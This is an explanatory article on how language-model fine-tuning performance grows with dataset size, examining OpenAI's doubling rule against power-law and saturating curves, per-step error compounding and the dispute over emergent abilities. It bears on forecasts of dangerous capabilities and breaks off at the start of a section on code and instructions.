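# How fine-tuning performance grows with training data, and what that implies for dangerous capabilities

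## Fine-tuning and the claim that each doubling of data brings the same gain

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. Companies use it to make a general model sort their email, for instance, or answer in a fixed format. Good examples take time and money to produce, so anyone who fine-tunes a model wants to know how much adding more would help. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has told its customers that each doubling of the number of examples brings roughly the same gain. People also cite this rule in arguments about AI safety, because it seems to show how much data rapid improvement would require.

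### Pretraining, base models and training examples

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, developers train the model to predict text from a very large general corpus, much of it from the open internet.

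The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion. It may come straight from pretraining, or it may already have had a lot of further training, as most chat models have.

Fine-tuning works the same way as pretraining but uses different text. As Sanders (2022) describes in *Best practices for classifying text with fine-tuned models*, the model reads the training data and predicts each next token, and when a prediction is wrong, the training program changes the weights to make the right token more likely next time. Fine-tuning is "supervised" when the dataset consists of example answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, producing output in a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions.

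OpenAI's early fine-tuning guide for GPT-3 users, reposted bilingually as *OpenAI 双语文档参考 Fine-tuning 微调*, gives the example of a website owner who wants to catch advertisements that name the wrong product or company. Each training example pairs an input, the prompt, with the desired output, the completion. One prompt contains a loft conversion firm and an advertisement promising straight teeth in weeks, and its completion is "no". Another contains an insurance company and an advertisement for insurance, and its completion is "yes". OpenAI advised at least 100 or so examples for each class, which makes about 200 pairs here. The owner uploads the file and training finishes in minutes or hours. The owner can then send the fine-tuned model a new advertisement and get back a yes or a no. The prompt no longer needs instructions or worked examples, because the model has learned the task from the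 training pairs.

### Loss and benchmark scores

To find out whether the training worked, the owner needs examples that the model did not train on. There are two common ways to measure performance on them.

The first is loss, the model's average prediction error on held-out text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is close to zero when that probability is high and large when it is low. In an example from the early guide, a model fine-tuned to label tweets receives one from somebody excited about a new blog post. It gives "positive" a log probability of −0.036 and "negative" one of −4.98, which are probabilities of about 96.5% and 0.7%. The loss on that token is 0.036 if the correct label is "positive" and 4.98 if it is "negative". Researchers report the average loss over all the held-out tokens.

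The second measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. One example is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It holds 8,500 grade school math problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In a typical problem, a baker shares four batches of two dozen cookies equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets (six). The score is the percentage of test problems on which the model's final answer is correct.

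A model's score can improve even as its loss gets worse. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on the same problems for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the training data. The model quickly began to overfit as measured by test loss, but the share of test problems it solved on the first attempt kept rising for almost the whole run. A claim about how "quality" grows with data therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

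The content of the examples matters as well as their number. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of the same size to give the final answer without the intermediate steps, it scored 5.2% instead of 20.6%.

### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI stated the rule publicly on 14 December 2021, when it opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to its customers. *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) says that the benefits begin with fewer than 100 examples and that "each doubling of the number of examples tends to improve quality linearly". OpenAI's early fine-tuning guide says that each doubling of the dataset "leads to a linear increase in model quality". It also advises users to start with at least a few hundred high-quality examples, ideally vetted by human experts, and says that performance tends to rise linearly with every doubling from there.

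"Linearly" in these sentences means that performance rises linearly with the number of doublings, not with the number of examples. If the advertisement checker got 80% of its test cases right after 250 examples, and each doubling added 3 percentage points, it would reach 83% with 500 examples, 86% with 1,000, 89% with 2,000 and 92% with 4,000. The first of those gains would require 250 new examples and the last would require 2,000. This is called logarithmic scaling, and steady gains require exponentially more data.

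Three more doublings would bring the score in the same example to 101%, so the rule cannot hold indefinitely for any score with a maximum. How far it can hold, and for which measures, is both a mathematical and an empirical question.

In his advice to users, Sanders qualified the doubling rule, calling it a "typical rule of thumb" and adding that it "really depends on the task and the training data". He presented the rule as a case of diminishing returns, and said that more complicated tasks need more data and bigger models tend to need less.

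### Estimating the gain with half the data

OpenAI's current *Fine-tuning best practices* still tells users to expect "a similar amount of improvement" from every doubling of the data. It suggests estimating the size of that improvement by fine-tuning one model on the whole dataset and another on half of it, then comparing their quality.

The gap between a model fine-tuned on half the dataset and one fine-tuned on all of it is the gain from the most recent doubling. If each doubling brings the same gain, the next will add about as much. For example, someone with 1,000 labelled advertisements whose model scores 83% when fine-tuned on half of them and 86% when fine-tuned on all of them can expect roughly 89% from 2,000, and can decide whether 3 points are worth labelling another 1,000.

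This test is easy to run and sensible for that decision, but it assumes that each doubling brings the same gain and cannot check this, because any two points lie on a straight line. Checking whether the gains are holding steady or shrinking would take at least a third model, trained on a quarter of the data. The scores are also noisy. On a test set of 500 advertisements, a score near 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a measured gap of 3 points could easily reflect a true gap of 1 or 5. It is reasonable to project one doubling ahead from such a measurement, but ten would be mostly guesswork.

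OpenAI also tells users to fix the quality of their examples before adding more, and says a little good data is generally more effective than a lot of poor data. It warns that if the people who labelled a text-extraction dataset agreed on only 70% of the extracts, the model is unlikely to do better than that. More labels of the same kind would not raise that limit, so doubling the data would eventually stop bringing the same gain.

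OpenAI is closing the self-serve fine-tuning service to which this advice applies. On 7 May 2026 it told developers that organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. On 2 July it extended this restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will lose access on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. For most, that will be 14 January 2027, the shutdown date OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that. The closure affects only OpenAI's service, and anyone who has a model's weights can still fine-tune it on their own computers.

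### Early evidence

OpenAI used the set of grade school maths problems to showcase its 2021 launch of fine-tuning. The company said fine-tuning made GPT-3 two to four times as accurate on them as prompting alone. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins allowing customers to fine-tune GPT-3* reports that the experiment used two sizes of the model and 8,000 examples. The improvement is large, but comparing fine-tuning with no fine-tuning doesn't show how accuracy changes as the number of examples grows.

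Two months before the company's product announcement, Cobbe and colleagues had tested how performance grows with data on one of the company's own hardest datasets, and they did not see the pattern the announcement would describe. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on training sets of different sizes, with three runs for each, and found that performance along the data dimension "does not appear to follow a log-linear trend", meaning that the gain was not the same for each doubling. They roughly estimated that the 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least 100 times more training data, some 750,000 problems, to solve 80% of the test set.

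*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) later passed that mark, reaching 81.5% with two models of 1.3 billion parameters each, one to generate candidate answers and one to pick the best. The training set held 12.3 million synthetic problems with Python solutions, all written by GPT-3.5, which is about 1,600 times as many problems as in the original training set. The result fits the view that high scores on this benchmark took far more data than the original dataset held, at least for models of that period. It cannot show whether the 2021 estimate was right, because Liu and colleagues also changed the size of the model, the source of the problems, the format of the solutions and the method of choosing an answer.

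A customer's results in the OpenAI announcement also fit the doubling rule awkwardly. Keeper Tax, which helps freelancers with their taxes, added around 500 training examples a week and gained about 1 percentage point of accuracy each week, going from 85% to 93% in about eight weeks. If the company began with 500 examples, the first week doubled its dataset and the eighth enlarged it by 12.5%, so under the rule the first week should have brought nearly six times the gain of the last. If it began with 10,000, the weekly gains should have been roughly equal, as they were. But then the 8 points came from less than half a doubling, and one more full doubling at the same rate would take accuracy past 100%. These are rounded figures from a product announcement, so they are weak evidence for or against the rule.

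The most detailed informal report from the period came from a hobbyist in the discussion of *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement*. In that post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, offered prizes for a dataset of text adventures annotated with the thoughts behind them, on which it hoped to fine-tune a language model. When someone asked how large the dataset would have to be, the hobbyist, who had fine-tuned GPT models on many datasets, replied that performance on typical tasks tends to improve smoothly and gradually with data over several orders of magnitude, though a few unusual tasks such as arithmetic behave differently.

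His example was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.1 billion parameters, which he had trained on posts from the blogging site Tumblr to run a bot there. The full dataset had about 120 million words, and he had compared it with smaller samples. The loss on held-out posts had not levelled off with the full dataset, and the model still sometimes made mistakes with the site's slang and the structure of its conversations.

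He also wrote that a model seems to grasp a task after little data, but that it may take perhaps several orders of magnitude more before further examples stop helping. A model that has partly mastered a task usually looks as if it fails at random some percentage of the time, rather than as if it understands some parts of the material and not others. This makes quality hard to judge from a few good outputs, which may come from a model that fails a tenth of the time or half the time. This evidence is one person's experience, and the only curve behind it shows loss, which he called hard to interpret. It supports smooth improvement over a wide range of dataset sizes, which is a weaker claim than equal gains from every doubling.

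### The safety inference

Some people find the doubling rule reassuring. If each equal gain in ability takes twice as much data as the one before, they argue, ability cannot rise suddenly. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to AI in general. It supposes that developers have already used a tenth of all books and internet text, and infers that the other nine tenths would bring only relatively small improvements. Applied to fine-tuning, the same reasoning implies that nobody could quickly turn a harmless base model into a dangerously capable one, because the examples would run out or become too expensive first.

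## What the claim means in mathematics and how the measure changes it

The reassuring argument depends on the shape of the curve relating performance to data, and on the measure of performance. "Each doubling brings the same gain" describes one of several possible shapes. A model that improves by equal steps on one measure can improve by shrinking or growing steps on another.

### Three curves

The doubling rule describes a logarithmic curve, score = a + b log₂ D, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and b is the gain per doubling (3 percentage points for the advertisement checker).

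A power law usually describes loss, with the formula L = E + A/D^β, where D is the amount of training data. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data removes. A/D^β is the reducible loss, where A sets its size and the data exponent β sets how fast it falls as D grows. Doubling D divides the reducible loss by 2^β, so each doubling removes the same fraction of what is left. That fraction is 6.7% when β is 0.1 and 15.9% when β is 0.25.

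A saturating curve is S-shaped when plotted against the number of doublings. Suppose a score starts near zero, has a ceiling of 100% and reaches 50% at 1,000 examples. One standard formula, score = 100/(1 + 1,000/D), gives 11% at 125 examples, then 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89% after each further doubling. The gains grow from 9 points to 17 and then shrink back to 9. Someone who measured only at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples would see two equal gains of 17 points and might conclude that the doubling rule held.

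### How a power law can look logarithmic

A power law with a small exponent is also easy to mistake for a logarithmic curve. If β = 0.1 and the reducible loss starts at 1, three successive doublings of the data reduce it to 0.933, 0.871 and 0.812. The gains are 0.067, 0.062 and 0.058, which look equal on a noisy plot. Growing the data from D₀ to D multiplies the reducible loss by (D/D₀)^−β. When β ln(D/D₀) is small, this factor is close to 1 − β ln(D/D₀), which is linear in the logarithm of the data.

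The two curves diverge over a longer range. Under the power law, the gain falls from 0.067 at the first doubling to 0.036 at the tenth, about half as much. If the gain stayed at 0.067, the reducible loss would reach zero after 15 doublings, whereas under the power law 35% of it would remain.

Under the formula, halving the reducible loss requires 2^(1/β) times as much data. That factor is 16 at β = 0.25 and 1,024 at β = 0.1. Someone with 1,000 examples would need 16,000 in the first case and about a million in the second, so a seemingly small difference in β can determine whether a project is practical.

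### How many measurements it takes to tell them apart

Testing a formula takes at least one more dataset size than the formula has adjustable constants. A logarithmic curve has two constants, so testing it takes at least three sizes. A power law with a floor has three (E, A and β), so it takes at least four. An S-shaped curve usually has four (its lower and upper limits, midpoint and steepness), so it usually takes at least five.

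The range of dataset sizes matters more than the number of sizes tested. Over an eightfold range, a power law with β = 0.1 departs from a straight line by at most about 0.5% of the starting reducible loss. Over a 1,024-fold range, the maximum departure is about 4%. With β = 0.25, it is already 8% over a 64-fold range. Five or six sizes spread over a factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore distinguish a power law from a straight line far better than the same number spread over a factor of eight. If β is small, the range needs to be closer to 1,000-fold.

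A narrow range of data sizes also leaves the irreducible loss undetermined. The curve with β = 0.1 and no irreducible loss falls from 1 to 0.812 over three doublings of the data. A curve with β = 0.25 and an irreducible loss of 0.54 can start and end at the same values and stay within 0.007 of the first curve in between. After ten more doublings, the first curve is at 0.41 and the second is at 0.59.

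Noise also makes the curves harder to tell apart. Hutter (2021) calculated in *Learning Curve Theory* that, for a simple learner, the random variation between runs grows relative to the error as the dataset gets larger. Researchers may have to average many runs to get a smooth curve, and repeated runs take the most compute on large datasets, where the curves differ most.

### Why theorists expect power laws

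Several theories predict a power law rather than a logarithmic curve, but each depends on an assumption about the data that may not hold in fine-tuning.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives a scaling law from geometry. An image consists of thousands of numbers, but real images vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of those ways is the dimension of the data, d. Training examples are points scattered over a d-dimensional surface, and the model fills in the answers between them. Halving the distance between neighboring points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet and 2^d times as many in general. If the correct answer changes smoothly across the surface, the loss shrinks as a power of that distance, so β is proportional to 1/d.

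Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, earlier used a similar argument to predict an exponent of about 4/d for growth in model size. If the same formula holds for data, β = 0.1 corresponds to 40 dimensions. Bahri and colleagues found that networks trained to imitate other networks followed the 4/d line, while image classifiers trained on standard datasets matched it less clearly.

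This derivation assumes that the model is large enough for data to be the only bottleneck. For the case where data are plentiful relative to the model's size, Bahri and colleagues derived an exponent of 1, at which doubling the data halves the remaining gap to the best loss that model can reach. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) treats the two cases together, assigning the slow, data-dependent exponent to whichever of data and model size is the bottleneck and the exponent of 1 to the other. The same dataset can therefore produce different exponents in different models.

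Hutter's theory uses a learner that only memorises, so it fails on any item it hasn't seen before. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the chance that the next item is new. This equals the sum of θ(1 − θ)^n over all items, where θ is the item's frequency. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(α+1) for some positive α. With such data the error follows a power law with β = α/(1 + α). The error falls slowly because many items are rare, and no realistic dataset contains them all.

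Without that tail, the power law disappears. If there are only 1,000 equally common items, the error falls exponentially, to about 37% after 1,000 examples, 14% after 2,000 and 2% after 4,000. A narrow fine-tuning task with few cases to cover may be closer to this than to the whole internet. Data can also be built up in layers, as sentences are from phrases and words. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), a model that must infer the rules of such a hierarchy has an S-shaped learning curve.

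Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced memorised items with skills. They assumed that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces (quanta), that the model learns the most frequently useful pieces first, and that the frequencies of use follow a power law. If the model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each piece, the loss again falls with exponent α/(α + 1).

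They tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles, in each of which the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles appeared much more often than others. The loss on a single puzzle stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. Because the drops came at different times for different puzzles, the average loss declined smoothly along roughly the predicted power law. A smooth overall curve is therefore compatible with sudden learning of each component skill.

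Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggested that predicting most tokens draws on many skills at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

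If skills do need a minimum number of relevant examples, the choice of examples can matter as much as their number. As an invented example, if a skill needed 50 relevant examples and appeared in one document in 10,000, a model would need 500,000 general documents to learn it, but only 50 examples chosen to teach it. The exponent measured on a broad corpus would then be a poor guide to a dataset built for one purpose.

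### Linear in what?

All these theories describe loss or error, while OpenAI's rule referred to "quality", and the choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's chance of getting one step of a task right from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and 99.99%. The table shows these four levels of accuracy on four measures. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The last column is the number of steps in a row that the model has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake.

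| Accuracy on one step | Loss | Log-odds | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 99% | 0.0101 | 4.6 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 6.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 6,931 |

Across the four models, accuracy rises by 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, and appears to have nearly stopped. At each step, the loss falls to about a tenth of its previous value, the log-odds rise by almost the same amount, and task length grows tenfold. If equal numbers of doublings separated the models, a plot of log-odds would fit the doubling rule, a plot of accuracy would show diminishing returns, and a plot of task length would show exponential growth.

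### Chained steps

The last column uses a formula with which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests understate progress. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t. Setting that equal to a required success rate s gives a length of t = ln s/ln p. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error and a 90% chance of completing about 10.

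The effect matters for the safety argument because many harmful projects require many steps in sequence. In the advertisement example, the score rose from 80% to 92% over four doublings of the data. If those were success rates on each step of a longer job, the longest job the model could finish at least half the time would grow from 3 steps to 8. Two more doublings at the same rate would raise the success rate to 98% and the length to 34 steps.

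Long tasks can still require far more training data. To raise the task length it has even odds of completing from 69 steps to 693, a model must cut its error rate on each step from 1% to 0.1%. If that error rate follows a power law with no floor, the cut takes 10^(1/β) times the data, which is 10,000 times at β = 0.25 and 10 billion times at β = 0.1. Task length then grows by only 19% or 7% with each doubling of the data. A floor would eventually stop this growth. A model whose error rate never falls below 0.5% will never have even odds of completing more than about 138 steps. Whether compounding gives rapid growth depends on how the error rate behaves close to zero, where a test of a few hundred questions can hardly measure it.

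The assumption of independent steps also fails for real models. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolated the ability to carry out repeated steps without a mistake.

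All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being right within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept that chance above 50% until turn 69, so its accuracy must have fallen. Larger models stayed right for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. The team did not fit a scaling law because no model family had more than four sizes.

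To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the answers in the record of earlier turns with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models stayed near-perfect when the record was clean, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at the task, may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern of earlier text.

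They then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate reasoning, even the largest models they tried could not do more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These four models would have scored much closer together on many short tests.

The experiments varied model size and the amount of reasoning, not the amount of fine-tuning data. Their task, adding up numbers, is far simpler than most real work, and Sinha and colleagues regarded success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. The formula overestimates success on long tasks when errors lead to further errors. It underestimates success when a model can notice and fix its mistakes, which real work often allows but the formula assumes is impossible.

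### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have long argued over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and that argument also involves the choice of measure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. GPT-3's score on a set of simple arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, then jumped. On a test of word meaning in context, models did no better than guessing until Google's PaLM reached 540 billion parameters.

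Wei and colleagues already knew that the measure might partly explain the jumps. On six of the tasks, loss improved among small models even though their scores did not. But they thought the measure was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to give partial credit for.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the measure explained most of the apparent jump. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. As the accuracy per token rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls by half a token at each step. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model that is right 0.3% of the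 time will usually score zero on 100 questions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the measure, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jumps disappeared when wrong tokens were counted instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

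The same mechanism can operate even when the doubling rule holds exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which an underlying score rises with the logarithm of scale and a model passes a test only above a certain score. Each doubling adds the same amount to the score, but the test result still jumps from fail to pass. If causing harm requires getting every step of a procedure right, the pass mark is a real feature of the task, and it is not very reassuring to call the jump an artefact of measurement.

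Later work has supported part of the 2023 argument and limited it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the smooth measures because a model can give the correct option on a multiple-choice test more probability without getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones. One of these measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. With four options that are correct equally often, a model that has learned nothing about the questions scores 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, but 0.75 if it spreads the probability evenly. The study still found sudden gains with continuous measures once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain point.

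Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. On a science test, the log probability of the correct answer correlated closely with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, that share fell to 40%, because the probabilities of the wrong options followed different patterns. Switching to the Brier score, which is smooth, did not restore the close correlation, so a smooth measure can hide a jump without making the result easier to predict.

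Chance also affects how sudden an improvement looks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition and tested on numbers longer than any they had seen in training. Models of the same size that differed only in their random starting point fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The same task showed a smooth rise or a sudden one depending on which runs a researcher picked.

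Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied individual training runs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random starting points for each model. They tracked the probability of the correct next token, a continuous measure. In several simple tasks, such as repeating a sequence, it stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the next. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When they copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. The models were small and the tasks simple, but because the measure was continuous, the jump did not come from the choice of a pass mark.

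The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the measure explains some reported leaps but not others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree on how unpredictable such leaps are.

Most of this evidence concerns larger models or longer pretraining rather than larger fine-tuning datasets. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) connects the two, finding that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and that more examples move the threshold further toward weaker models. The study describes the shift with a power of the logarithm of the number of examples, so each further shift takes more data than the last. The effect of a given dataset therefore depends on how close the base model already was to the threshold.

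## Measured curves for supervised fine-tuning

Experiments that measure loss give the most regular results, which support a power law with slowly shrinking gains. Task scores are less regular. Some rise by roughly equal steps with each doubling of the training data, others by shrinking or growing steps, and two teams found curves with opposite shapes using the same base models.

### Loss in translation and summarisation

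Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Google (2024) made some of the most detailed measurements of loss in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They pretrained their own models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on three tasks: translating English into German, translating English into Chinese, and summarising articles in four languages.

They compared three ways of fine-tuning. Full tuning changes every weight in the model. The other two leave those weights unchanged and train a small set of new ones. Prompt tuning puts a row of trainable vectors in front of the input. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large matrices. For example, a square matrix with 2,048 rows has about 4.2 million weights, but the two thin matrices that LoRA trains instead can have as few as 16,384 in total. LoRA increased the smallest model's weight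 count by 0.19%, and prompt tuning by 0.017%.

Loss followed a power law in the amount of fine-tuning data for all three methods, but the data exponent β varied by a factor of ten.

| Task | Full tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| English to Chinese | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Summarisation | 0.087 | 0.03 | 0.025 |

At β = 0.15, each doubling of the data removes 9.9% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 100 times the data. At β = 0.025, a doubling removes only 1.7%, and halving the loss would take about a trillion times the data, so in practice more data hardly helps. Zhang and colleagues tried training more added weights by raising the rank of LoRA's matrices from 4 to 128, but saw almost no improvement.

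They also looked for a single law covering both data and model size, and chose L = A/(X^α D^β) + E, where X is the number of parameters and D the number of fine-tuning examples. Under this law, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss whatever the model's size. A larger model has less reducible loss, so the same fraction is a smaller amount. For full tuning on English-to-German translation, α was 0.52, so doubling the model's size removes 30% of the reducible loss, as much as using 11 times the data. Each doubling of the data reduces the loss of a 16-billion-parameter model by only about a quarter as much as that of a 1-billion-parameter model.

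The alternative law adds a term for data to a term for model size, so doubling the data brings the same gain in a model of any size. Zhang and colleagues held out the largest model and the largest datasets and tested how well each law predicted their results. On English to German translation, the average error across model sizes was 0.0048 for the multiplicative law and 0.0079 for the additive one. On summarisation, the additive law did slightly better (0.013 against 0.014), so the case for the multiplicative law is modest. Both laws predicted poorly for the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model with LoRA and prompt tuning. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the model's unstable pretraining and the small number of model sizes used to fit the laws.

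The fitted values of the irreducible loss, E, are a reason not to extrapolate these curves far. For summarisation, E was 0.98 with full tuning, 0.2 with LoRA and 0.0005 with prompt tuning. It is hard to believe that the same task has an irreducible loss near zero with prompt tuning, the weakest method. The data covered only three or four doublings, which is too few to determine E when β is this small.

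No method was best everywhere. Full tuning has the steepest curve, so it does best with enough data, but with a few thousand examples the small-addition methods do better because they rely more on what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues suggested prompt tuning or LoRA for a few thousand examples, LoRA for somewhat more, and full tuning for millions. Where the curves cross depends on the model's size and on the height and slope of both curves, which differ from task to task, and they found no crossing point that carried over between tasks. The crossing points are also partly guesswork, because they tested the small additions on 8,000 to 100,000 examples and full tuning on at least 100,000, or a million for Chinese. In most cases, full tuning also reduced the model's ability to learn from a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data often reduced it further.

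### A slow start on small datasets

In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 open models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instruction tasks. The datasets started at 200 examples and doubled 13 times, to 1.6 million, which is more doublings than in any other experiment described here. The team ran every size three times. These sizes include the range that most people who fine-tune a model work in, since few have 100,000 examples.

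Loss fell slowly on the smallest datasets, then faster as the curve settled into a power law. The dataset size at which this happened depended on the model and the task. A plain power law cannot fit this shape, because on logarithmic axes it can only keep its slope or flatten. Lin and colleagues added a term for the amount of task data that pretraining was equivalent to, which cut the average fitting error from 0.036 to 0.007 with the same number of adjustable constants. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases.

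In the slow phase, each doubling of the data improves performance more than the one before, so OpenAI's half-data test would underestimate the next gain. Small samples can also be misleading when choosing a model. When Lin and colleagues ranked models by their loss after fine-tuning on a small subset, the ranking correlated poorly, and sometimes negatively, with the results on the full dataset. They instead start with the largest practical subset and keep halving it. Once the results no longer fall on a straight line, they discard the smaller sizes and extrapolate from the rest.

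### School mathematics

The best evidence that a task score rises in equal steps comes from GSM8K, the set of school math problems on which Cobbe and colleagues had not found this pattern. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, 2023) fine-tuned seven of Meta's open LLaMA models on portions of the training set ranging from 1/32 of the problems to all 7,400. They concluded that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the training data doubles, and that the pattern is stable over the largest four sizes. The table gives their accuracy figures for five of the models, in percent, with the average gain in percentage points.

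| Model | 925 problems | 1,850 | 3,700 | 7,400 | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17.9 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 35.9 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 19.5 | 27.4 | 36.1 | 43.0 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA 33B | 39.3 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 5.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 46.0 | 50.4 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 57.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 |

The smaller models gain roughly the same amount with each doubling, given that a score near 50% on this test has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If LLaMA 7B kept gaining 6 points per doubling, it would reach 80% after about seven more doublings, at 1.2 million problems. Cobbe and colleagues had similarly estimated that GPT-3 would need at least 100 times more data.

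The rule fits the larger models less well. Over the full range of data, successive doublings improved the 65-billion-parameter model by 10.6, 6.5, 4.4, 5.2 and 3.7 points. LLaMA 2 70B gained 25 points between about 230 and 460 problems and little after that. The gains also shrink in log-odds, so the ceiling at 100% does not explain the pattern. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the better models had already learned much of the reasoning in pretraining, so the examples added less. The 65-billion-parameter model solved 50.9% of the problems with eight worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed about 3,700 training problems to clearly beat that.

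Adding more solutions to the same problems also improves accuracy, but by much less per doubling than adding new problems. New problems are hard to write, so Yuan and colleagues had their fine-tuned LLaMA 7B attempt each training problem 100 times and added the correct solutions to the training set. Increasing the number of these solutions from about 12,500 to 400,000 raised accuracy from 37.5% to 43.6%, or 1.2 points per doubling, compared with about 5 for new problems.

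Performance can keep improving over much more data when the problems are newly generated. *MathScale* (2024) reports "nearly logarithmic growth" in LLaMA 2 7B's performance on ten sets of maths questions, using up to two million training examples that a program composed from a fixed list of mathematical concepts.

### Code, instructions and other skills

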